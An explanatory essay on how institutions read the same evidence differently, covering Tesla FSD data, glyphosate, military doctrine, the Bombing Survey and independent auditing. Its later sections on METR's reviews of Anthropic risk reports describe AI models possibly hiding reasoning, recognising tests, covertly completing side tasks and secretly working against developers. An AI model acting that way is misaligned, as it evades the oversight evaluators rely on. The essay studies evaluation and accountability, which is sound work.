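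Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) is based on letters and emails the news agency obtained through public records requests. In November 2024, Tesla sent RDW a link to its public safety report and claimed that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads". Soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla manager sent the Swedish authorities slides with the claims that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver and that the system could have saved 32,000 lives.

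RDW told Reuters that it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics, but did not say whether it had assessed Tesla's American figures. An investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency, which approves vehicles in Sweden, declined to comment on the slides but said the agency looks "beyond headline figures". The agency did not say what else Tesla had sent.

Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions, but it has published a much more careful version of its case in *Article 39*. There, the company separates crashes by road type and admits that it can't adjust for traffic, weather or time of day. It asks readers to treat the comparisons as associations, "not as causal estimates".

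The type of road matters a great deal. According to Tesla, 63% of the miles that its North American customers drove with FSD in 2025 were on highways, compared with 46% of the miles they drove by hand in Teslas with modern safety features. Suppose, for illustration, that FSD makes no difference at all, and that there is one crash per 10 million miles on highways and four per 10 million miles on other roads, whoever is driving. The overall rates would then be:

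- with FSD: 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 4 = 2.11 crashes per 10 million miles;
- by hand: 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 4 = 2.62 crashes per 10 million miles.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) appears to cut crashes by about 20% only because people use it more on safer roads. In its longer document, Tesla removes this false advantage by comparing highway miles with highway miles. But FSD could still look safer than it is on one type of road if drivers switch it off in snow or heavy traffic.

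Tesla's own figures also show how much the choice of comparison cars matters. On local access roads, Teslas using FSD had a major collision rate 40% lower than Teslas driven manually with modern safety features, and 71% lower than older Teslas without those features. Both comparisons used the same FSD crashes and miles.

Reuters found that Tesla's slides also counted the company's own crashes only when an airbag went off, but compared them with a national rate that included much milder crashes. If one crash in three triggers an airbag, this mismatch alone makes a car look three times as safe. Together with the road effect in the example, it would make a system with no benefit seem to go almost four times as far between crashes. FSD may still have a benefit, but the sevenfold figure is a poor measure of its size.

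RDW's comparison avoids several of these faults because it compared new Teslas with each other on European roads, but it covers a small amount of driving. Tesla reports that engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. If such collisions occur at random, that result is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about one every 264,000 miles. Trained engineers may also supervise the system better than customers do. Tesla's stronger evidence on crashes comes from North America, but RDW itself warned in April that the American and European versions are not comparable.

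RDW's conclusion was more modest than Tesla's. In April it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver strictly, and by June its wording was "at least as safe as". RDW did not claim in either month that FSD was seven times safer than an average driver. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system available and without "relevant incidents", a term RDW did not define. RDW also required Tesla to report on the system every month instead of every year.

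The clearest objection from a Swedish authority was that FSD could exceed the speed limit, a concern that did not depend on crash rates. It came from the Swedish Transport Administration, which runs the country's roads and is separate from the Transport Agency. In a letter described by Just Auto, the administration argued that automated systems that "systematically exceed legal speed limits" would undermine both the law and the expected safety gains. It recommended a vote against EU approval unless that function was removed.

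Tesla has publicly responded that FSD keeps up with other cars. It reports 708 samples of European driving above the detected limit, and says that in 98% of the high-speed cases FSD went no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. The Swedish road authority could accept that figure and still object, because Tesla was asking whether breaking the limit was normal and safe, while the authority was asking whether a machine should be allowed to break it at all. Even perfect crash data would not fully resolve this disagreement.

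Tesla later met most of the Swedish demand. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved changes, at Tesla's request, that limit how far FSD can exceed the speed limit. On a 100 km/h road, the maximum falls from 150 to 110 km/h. The changes don't remove the function.

Sweden's position may also have softened for political reasons. *Sweden signals it will vote yes on EU-wide FSD Supervised approval* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in September the country's infrastructure minister called EU-wide approval of such systems the government's "starting point and ambition". The article relies on a screenshot of a letter that someone posted on X, and a stated ambition doesn't guarantee a yes vote. Meanwhile, Finland's transport agency was assessing the system for Finnish conditions on the basis of the Dutch approval (Traficom, 2026).

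The dispute was still open at the start of December. EU-wide approval needs support from 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. The *Q&A* (2026) from ETSC, a European road safety group, gives December 15 as a possible date for the vote. An ETSC spokesman had earlier suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for independent checking, which would at least let outsiders argue from the same data.

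### Glyphosate

Much of the dispute over whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer arose because two authorities used different records and asked different questions, although people often cite it as a case of opposite readings of the same science. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. IARC used only publicly available studies, while the EU's reviewers also had unpublished ones from manufacturers. IARC considered commercial weedkillers that mix glyphosate with other chemicals, whereas EFSA's conclusion was about glyphosate itself.

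IARC also classifies only hazards, meaning things that can cause cancer under some conditions. It does not estimate risk, which is how likely they are to cause cancer at the doses people encounter. EU regulators had to consider risk because they were deciding whether farmers could keep using glyphosate. In 2016 a separate panel convened by the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency judged that glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer, which is compatible with IARC's classification.

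The difference between hazard and risk doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because EFSA also assessed the hazard and disagreed with IARC about it. In some of the animal studies that both bodies reviewed, IARC found sufficient evidence of cancer and EFSA did not. Only those shared studies can show how two readers reach different conclusions from the same record.

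## How did armed forces draw opposite doctrines from the same wars?

Armed forces study other countries' wars for lessons, and what officers look for depends on doctrine, an organisation's settled belief about how things work. Suppose an army trains its cavalry to charge. Its observers will arrive with their conclusions partly formed, notice any charge that succeeds, and look for special circumstances when one fails. Anyone with prior beliefs does some of this, and it can be rational. But an army also builds its training, weapons and promotions around its beliefs, which makes them unusually hard to change.

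### What the observers saw in Manchuria

Russia and Japan went to war in 1904–05, fighting mainly in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. By April 1904, 34 foreign officers had gathered in Tokyo to accompany the Japanese armies, according to Roads to the Great War (2020), and others went to the Russian side. They saw trenches, barbed wire, machine guns and rapid-firing artillery, and large numbers of attackers dying. Ten years later, European generals sent infantry against the same weapons.

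The armies took the Russo-Japanese War seriously. Britain printed many of its officers' reports and produced three official histories. Tachikawa's (立川) *フランスから見た日露戦争* ("The Russo-Japanese War Seen from France") cites 16 sets of lessons that the French general staff compiled between 1905 and 1907.

Towle (1998), in *Aspects of the Russo Japanese War*, argues that the British observers largely saw what they expected to see. For example, cavalry on both sides mostly dismounted and fought with carbines (short rifles). Observers could have concluded, as historians now do, that machine guns and barbed wire had made charges suicidal, but most blamed poor Russian and Japanese cavalry or unsuitable ground. Either explanation could have been true, but a cavalry officer could use them to dismiss almost any failure, in this war or a later one.

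The disagreement about infantry had much worse consequences. Several British observers, between them covering both armies, reported that each side had started spreading out its soldiers so that fire from the trenches would kill fewer of them. A year after the war, General Sir John French, who would lead the British army in France in 1914, expected future wars to be static and dominated by firepower, with movement possible only in the dark.

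General Sir Ian Hamilton, who was with the Japanese, came to nearly the opposite view. According to RealClearHistory's *Bias, Rejection of Military History Stunts Growth* (2022), he told the British Indian Army that disciplined and determined infantry would always win, even against entrenched positions. He had seen such attacks himself, and The Spectator (1907) quotes his account of one on Terayama Hill, where the noise of the firing made the onlookers "shiver with excitement". But he was not at Port Arthur, the fortified Russian base far to the south, where barbed wire and machine guns stopped the Japanese infantry. So Hamilton and the officers who saw Port Arthur were generalising from different battles.

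Officers in London could read reports from both South Africa and Manchuria, and they still disagreed. After the Boer War of 1899–1902, the War Office concluded that firepower now decided battles. Brigadier Kiggell said that the fighting in Manchuria had proved this wrong: "Victory is now won actually by the bayonet, or by the fear of it." Michael Howard's essay *Men against Fire* (1984) is about what soldiers expected of war in 1914. Roads to the Great War, which draws on it, describes a general consensus that massed bayonet assaults were still possible and increasingly necessary.

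Readers could even find support for both views in the same observer's accounts. Colonel Tulloch of the Indian Army was among those who reported the wider spacing, but he also wrote that determined attackers would eventually have to use the bayonet. A New Zealand newspaper in the Papers Past archive reprinted that remark in August 1914.

### Did the evidence favour either side?

The officers who believed in attack had evidence for their view, because Japanese assaults took positions and Japan won the war. *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* (2010) argues that they had compelling military reasons to stress the offensive spirit and did not believe that courage alone could overcome firepower. An army that has to recapture lost ground must eventually attack. If attacking has become more dangerous, its commanders can reasonably conclude that their troops need more determination as well as more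 guns.

Part of the disagreement was therefore only apparent. Firepower can dominate the battlefield while determined attacks still succeed, though with terrible casualties. But the two sides held incompatible views on how infantry should advance. One thought soldiers had to spread out to have any chance against machine guns, and the other rejected this.

The record gave believers in the bayonet less support than they claimed. The Japanese broke into Port Arthur after heavy artillery had pulverised its defences, and they forced the Russians out of Liaoyang and Mukden by marching around them. Wenger's *Lessons Not Learned* says that frontal attacks on Port Arthur never fully broke the defence, although the fourth partly succeeded. According to RealClearHistory, incompetent Russian generals also made the attackers look better than they were, and HistoryNet judges that nearly every Japanese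 victory involved heavier losses than necessary. An observer who credited courage for these victories needed to separate its effect from those of the artillery, the flanking marches and the enemy's mistakes. Comparing assaults with similar artillery support but different spacing between soldiers would have been a start.

The British army had already begun to spread out its infantry during the Boer War, and its observers' reports from Manchuria supported the change. Conservative officers fought it bitterly, and Towle writes that their views gradually prevailed as the war receded into the past. New evidence from Manchuria can't explain why they prevailed, because the reports had not changed.

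The printed record was also incomplete. General Sir Montagu Gerard, who led the British observers on the Russian side, wrote some of the best reports and foresaw more than many of his colleagues, but the army never printed them. Towle calls the omission ominous but not surprising. There may be a more innocent explanation, since Gerard had died during the campaign.

Selective reading can lead to the right answer. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, was planning the battleship *Dreadnought* when he received reports from Captain Pakenham, who had watched a naval battle from the Japanese flagship in August 1904. Fisher concluded from them that future battles would be fought at very long range, which suited his ship. But Pakenham also claimed that the Japanese fired more accurately once they stopped controlling their guns centrally. Fisher rejected that claim because he wanted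 central control.

Fisher's critics could fairly accuse him of picking the evidence he liked, but he was right about central control, since all effective naval gunnery in the First World War used it. Pakenham already believed that each gun crew should aim for itself, so Fisher had some reason to distrust his account of why the shooting improved.

### The United States Strategic Bombing Survey

In November 1944, the US government set up a much larger effort to learn from a war. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) describes its original mission as an "impartial and expert study" of the air attack on Germany. But the government also wanted the study to help plan the future American armed forces, so its findings would affect which service got which jobs and the money for them.

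The Survey had posts for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men. Its European summary, reprinted in Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), reports that its staff inspected several hundred German factories, cities and other areas, and questioned thousands of Germans, including almost all the surviving political and military leaders. They often followed close behind the advancing troops to save records from destruction, and four of them died. They found documents in barns, caves, a hen house and, twice, in coffins. They could not visit targets in territory held by the Soviet army.

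Some of their findings were unwelcome to believers in bombing. American airmen had entered the war convinced they could hit individual factories, but only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) of the aiming point. British raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 did not substantially affect German war production. The Survey studied ten of these cities in detail and found that production usually recovered within a few weeks. It said it could not separate the effect of later city raids from that of the many other forces damaging German industry at the same time.

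President Truman asked for a similar study of Japan on August 15, 1945, the day Japan announced its surrender. About 1,100 people worked from a headquarters in Tokyo, according to *Summary Report on Pacific War* (D’Olier, 1946). They gathered Japanese records and questioned officers, officials, industrialists, politicians and ordinary civilians. They did most of the intensive work between October and mid-December.

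The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey made a much bolder causal claim about Japan, holding that air supremacy was the main factor in the timing of its surrender. The Survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered before December 31, 1945, and "in all probability prior to 1 November 1945", even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or any plan to invade. American forces were due to invade on November 1.

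Japan had surrendered nine days after the first atomic bomb and a week after the Soviet Union declared war, while conventional bombing and a naval blockade continued. The Survey had declined to separate the causes of Germany's industrial collapse, but it now claimed to know what would have happened in Japan without several of the possible causes of surrender. It said it based this opinion on all the facts and on the testimony of Japanese leaders, but that testimony was mixed. Prince Fumimaro Konoye, a former prime minister, told the Survey that without the atomic bomb the war would probably have lasted through the end of the year.

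### Gentile's criticism and the fight over the budget

The historian Gian Gentile argues in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* (2001) that the Survey was less impartial than its reputation suggests. In his account, its questions came from the American air force's theory that bombers win by destroying an enemy's capacity to make war. Its staff could find that a particular raid had failed, but they were much less likely to ask whether this kind of bombing was the right way to fight.

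Paul Nitze, the vice-chairman of the Survey in Japan, gave critics another reason for doubt. He wrote in his memoirs that, before the atomic bomb fell, he had expected Japan to surrender by November 1945 even without it. If he remembered correctly, one of the Survey's leaders already had its most famous conclusion in mind before anyone had questioned any Japanese officials. But he published the memoirs more than forty years later, and may have remembered his forecast as more exact than it was.

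The Survey's defenders can point to its European report, since a group that only wanted to promote air power would hardly have published the 20% figure or written that attacks on German submarine bases "accomplished little". They can also point out that the early-surrender claim didn't depend on testimony alone, since Japan had lost most of its merchant ships and was running short of food and fuel. Both are good points, and they support the Survey's finding that Japan was beaten. They don't justify its confidence about the date, because a beaten government can take a long time to give up. The Survey acknowledged that Japan's political system had delayed the decision to surrender.

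By 1949, the Air Force had become independent of the Army and was competing with the Navy for a shrinking budget. The Air Force was buying the B-36, a bomber that could reach the Soviet Union from American bases. In April, the secretary of defense cancelled a giant aircraft carrier that the Navy wanted. The House Armed Services Committee took up the dispute that October.

Gentile describes how both services drew on the Survey. They picked different findings from the same published reports. Air Force witnesses relied on the Survey's judgement that Allied air power had been decisive in western Europe. Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had led the Survey's naval analysts in Japan, used its findings to argue that bombing cities was ineffective as well as immoral.

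Each service could also find support in the findings on Japan. According to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), Allied aircraft dropped 160,800 tons of bombs on Japan's home islands, of which the Army's B-29 bombers dropped 147,000 tons (about 91%) and Navy aircraft 6,800 tons (about 4%). An Air Force officer could conclude that land-based bombers had beaten Japan. A naval officer could answer that most of the B-29s flew from islands the fleet had helped to capture, and that submarines had already cut off much of Japan's oil and raw materials. The term "air supremacy" could also include carrier aircraft, although the published summary left out some of the praise for them that had appeared in drafts.

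The committee had to decide how to prepare for a possible atomic war with the Soviet Union, and neither argument could settle that. Both services were using the Survey as if what worked in one set of circumstances would work in another, although its European report had warned readers against that assumption.

### Telling a doctrinal reading from a sound inference

Three questions help to show how far a reading depends on doctrine:

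- Did the reader hold the conclusion before the evidence came in?
- Has the reader named a finding that would refute it?
- Does the reader's budget or mission depend on it?

Holding a conclusion in advance is not a fault in itself. Someone who predicts a result and then observes it has better support than someone who invents an explanation afterwards, provided the prediction could have failed. An early conclusion becomes suspicious when people don't revise it at all after seeing evidence against it. Konoye's answer should at least have made the Survey less certain about November 1, but the Survey's wording doesn't suggest that it did.

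The question about refutation is the most useful of the three because it tests the claim rather than the person who makes it. The Survey's conclusion about the early British city raids does well on this test, because a lasting fall in production across the ten cities would have counted against it, and the Survey looked for one. The excuse for cavalry does badly, because cavalry's defenders could always call the ground unsuitable after a failed charge. They could have fixed this by describing suitable ground and competent cavalry before the next war. The early-surrender claim falls between these two. Nobody could rerun the autumn of 1945, but the Survey could have said what testimony would have changed its conclusion.

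A reader's stake in the answer is a reason to check the reading harder, as the experiments with assigned sides suggest, but it doesn't prove the reading wrong. Fisher's case for his ship depended on his reading of Pakenham, and he was right. The Air Force and the Navy both had budgets at stake in 1949, so their interests give no reason to doubt one more than the other. A reading deserves extra trust when it goes against the reader's interest. The 20% figure is an example, because it embarrassed the airmen whose work the Survey might have been expected to praise.

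AI companies and regulators could ask the same questions about their own interpretations. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an outlier. That claim would be much stronger if the company said how many similar break-ins, over what period, would show it was wrong. A regulator who suspects that small incidents form a dangerous pattern should likewise be able to describe a year of incident reports that would show there was no such pattern.

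## Does independent review bring readings closer?

Even if a company states in advance what would prove it wrong, it still decides whether the evidence does so. An outsider with no budget or doctrine at stake could decide instead. But people call reviewers "independent" for different reasons, and a reviewer who is independent of the company in one respect can depend on it heavily in another.

### Five points of independence

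Five questions help separate these: who chooses the reviewer, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls access to the record, and who may edit or redact the findings.

The NTSB, which investigated EgyptAir 990, does well on all five. The law puts it in charge of investigating civil air accidents in the United States, so no airline selects it, and Congress funds it. It decides what to examine, can issue subpoenas, and votes on its own findings. Yet it relies on the companies under investigation for expertise. It invites "parties", such as the aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to lend it their specialists, so a Boeing engineer may help to examine a Boeing part. The NTSB accepts this conflict of interest because few other people know how the part works. To limit the conflict's effect, it excludes lawyers and insurers and writes the analysis itself, and the parties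 can only propose findings.

A commercial auditor, such as an accountancy firm that checks a company's books, works for the company it examines. AI developers mostly use two other arrangements. In an invited review, a developer asks an outside body to examine a document or an incident and answers its questions. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or longer, with access closer to an employee's. Individual agreements differ, but the typical terms are:

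| | NTSB investigation | Invited review | Embedded evaluator | Commercial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The law | The developer | The developer | The company |
| Who pays? | Congress | Often the reviewer's donors | The developer or the reviewer's donors | The company |
| Who sets the scope? | The NTSB | The developer, after negotiation | The developer, after negotiation | Largely law and professional standards |
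| Who controls access? | The NTSB, by subpoena if necessary | The developer, request by request | The developer, which opens many systems at the start | The company, often under a legal duty |
| Who may edit or redact? | The NTSB | Often the developer, sometimes with a veto | The developer, within agreed limits | The auditor |

The answers affect one another. An accountant can write whatever opinion she thinks is right, but a company that dislikes it can replace her the next year, so her control over the text gives her less independence than it seems to. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from factories in India.

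### Auditors who could not be chosen

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. This happened under rules that looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for an inaccurate report, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

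Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. They randomly selected about half of the plants for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
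- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of these plants. They did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator, so the researchers could compare both groups' reports with measurements close to the true values.

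Under the ordinary system, 29% of readings were false passes, in which the auditor reported pollution below the legal limit but the repeat measurement was above it. Many of the reported figures were just under the limit. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

The same auditors reported more truthfully when the plant could neither choose nor pay them, so the reform did not depend on finding more honest people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and the improvement held up when the researchers compared each firm's work in one group with its own work in the other.

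About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include closure, for plants far above the limit.

Because Duflo and colleagues made all four changes together, they can't say how much random assignment would have achieved alone. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. A reputation for leniency would still bring in work if auditors weren't assigned at random.

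Only some of this applies to AI. A second laboratory can test the same wastewater, and if its figure is very different, somebody has probably made a mistake or lied. Nobody can similarly measure whether a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is "very low". But a second team could regrade a random fifth of the transcripts from a safety test, or rerun the test from saved files, and the evaluator's pay could depend on how closely the results matched.

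Random assignment also requires a pool of auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes AI developers turning to "a handful of small third-party groups".

### Printing the disagreement

International aviation has a procedure for disputes between honest readers, which better incentives can't settle. It is in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the rules for accident investigations issued by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO.

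One state leads the investigation, normally the one where the accident happened. The states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured may each appoint a representative, who can examine the wreckage and see the relevant evidence. Before publishing, the lead state sends these states its draft and normally allows 60 days for comments. It must amend the report to include the substance of a comment or, if the state that made the comment wishes, append it to the report. Appended comments are supposed to cover specific technical points that the states could not agree on.

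The procedure records a disagreement without ending it, as the EgyptAir 990 case shows.

The record of the disagreement is still useful. The dissenting state has usually seen the evidence, so its comments are more likely to reflect a different reading of that evidence than access to different records. The comments also have to be specific enough for someone else to check. For example, an engineer with better data on the 767 could repeat Egypt's aileron calculation years later. The lead investigators also know as they write that readers will find the other side's answer in the same document.

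AI reviews rarely work this way. The public has not seen OpenAI's comments on METR's drafts about Hugging Face. Under Annex 13's rule, any substantial comment that METR rejected could have appeared at the back of the report. The rule would not have revealed the comments METR accepted, because aviation investigators also work accepted comments into the text without marking them.

### What METR and Anthropic agreed on

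METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to the aviation model, because the public can read the company's argument beside the reviewer's objections. METR reviewed three reports between August 2025 and May 2026. Each time, it accepted Anthropic's main conclusion and rejected part of the reasoning.

The first report dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but was less convinced by Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR argued that recognising a test might be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down. If so, good behaviour in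 Anthropic's tests would be weaker evidence than the company thought.

One of METR's questions led Anthropic to change its reading. METR asked how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning, since a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

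An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9. These totals understate how many issues METR and Anthropic resolved, because some of the published issues were new. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with METR's review and with another by an internal team, but did not endorse every concern. It thought more time and discussion could have settled some disagreements.

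The second report made the same claim about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two major objections. First, it thought the model could probably tell that many of Anthropic's test scenarios were artificial, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. Second, it thought Anthropic had little evidence of what the model was unable to do. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones but kept both major objections.

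Private information sometimes eased one of METR's concerns while raising another. Opus 4.6 had scored worryingly well on a test of whether it could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the score but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

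The third review best shows what an outsider can add. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, and reported that none thought it could.

But three of them had first said it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that following up only on the answers that implied more risk could bias the result. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic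 had put strong pressure on anyone. A larger problem was that the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40%, which is not "very low", would have had to choose it.

METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for counting a missing response as a negative one. One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR had made the same mistake two months earlier, when it wrote in its review of the sabotage report that all five had changed their answers. It discovered the mistake only when Anthropic sent it more material for the later review.

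METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if Anthropic's original report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

### Only a third reading?

A sceptic could say that METR merely added a third reading of the survey. Anthropic took the survey as good evidence that the model was not close to replacing a researcher. An outsider might take the five original answers as a sign that it was close. METR thought the survey showed little either way.

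That third reading still helped by removing the counting error from the dispute and showing that the next survey would be more informative with more respondents, neutral wording, and an answer option such as "below 1%". It could not settle how much evidence a company needs before calling a risk very low, because that depends on a decision threshold.

A review is more likely to end a dispute if someone with authority has agreed to act on it. The FDA, for example, ordered a re-examination of the RECORD trial and acted on it, even though the result did not persuade every critic. No authority had to base a decision on METR's reviews.

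Poor tests also limit what any reviewer can do, including an independent one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings in which people test a model (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Does dependence on goodwill soften the findings?

METR agreed with Anthropic in all three reviews, which could mean that the risks were low or that METR did not want to lose its access. Anthropic had the right to check all three reviews before publication, and in 2026 it could have vetoed them. METR says the checks led to one change, the rewording of a minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6.

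Anthropic also let METR say publicly that it was carrying out the 2026 reviews, so people would have noticed if one had failed to appear. This protects well against suppression but much less against softening, because a reviewer who tones down a criticism before sending the draft leaves no trace of the change.

METR's harsh criticism of the survey is evidence that it did not heavily soften its reviews. It said publicly that a company's main evidence did not support the company's conclusion, which is awkward to say about a host. But none of the three reviews required telling Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to use, and agreement in easier cases is a poor guide to what METR would do in that situation.

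The Gujarat case suggests checking this by comparing the same reviewer's work under different terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information but had no right to approve the publication. If METR's judgements of Anthropic were consistently harsher there than in the reviews Anthropic could veto, the veto would be a likely cause. The comparison would be rough, since the documents address different questions. Even without a veto, the companies could refuse to take part next time, and METR says the project was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

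The developer's own employees can also become cautious. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. If so, an evaluator might receive every file it requests without learning which others it should have requested.

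### The new arrangements in late 2026

The most widely signed commitment is a voluntary accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House on September 29. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. Under that wording, each company can choose the auditor and negotiate the other four points.

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more than this. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

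Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may describe what kind of material was removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch).

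These terms are a clear improvement on those in the spring, when Anthropic could veto METR's reviews. The terms on access and editing have changed most. Anthropic still chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors regulators station permanently in the largest banks, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

METR is the only evaluator on these terms. UA.News describes a middle tier of evaluators who get less information but have the same freedom to publish, and a lower tier who can publish their narrow reviews only with Anthropic's permission. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lower tier.

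Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

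Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole may be far too large to depend on one client, but the staff who run the partnership could still have a lot to lose from an unfavorable report.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on November 16, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

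- **Apollo** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR proposed.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
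- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week, but the logs don't show it and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't report it. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

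Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators work on short pilots, have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and can talk only to certain staff. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI had not met the pledge under the November terms, but it could still do so, since it calls this a first phase and plans a longer assessment by Transluce in early 2027.

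Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed other remedies. Under AB 1405, the state would keep a register of AI auditors and give people a way to report their misconduct. Under SB 813, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would give a developer a defence in some lawsuits. Gujarat's experience suggests that these measures may not be enough. It had certified auditors and a procedure for removing bad ones, but 29% of their readings were still false passes while the plants chose and paid them. If developers could choose among several certifiers, the most lenient would have an advantage unless the state regularly repeated some of their work.

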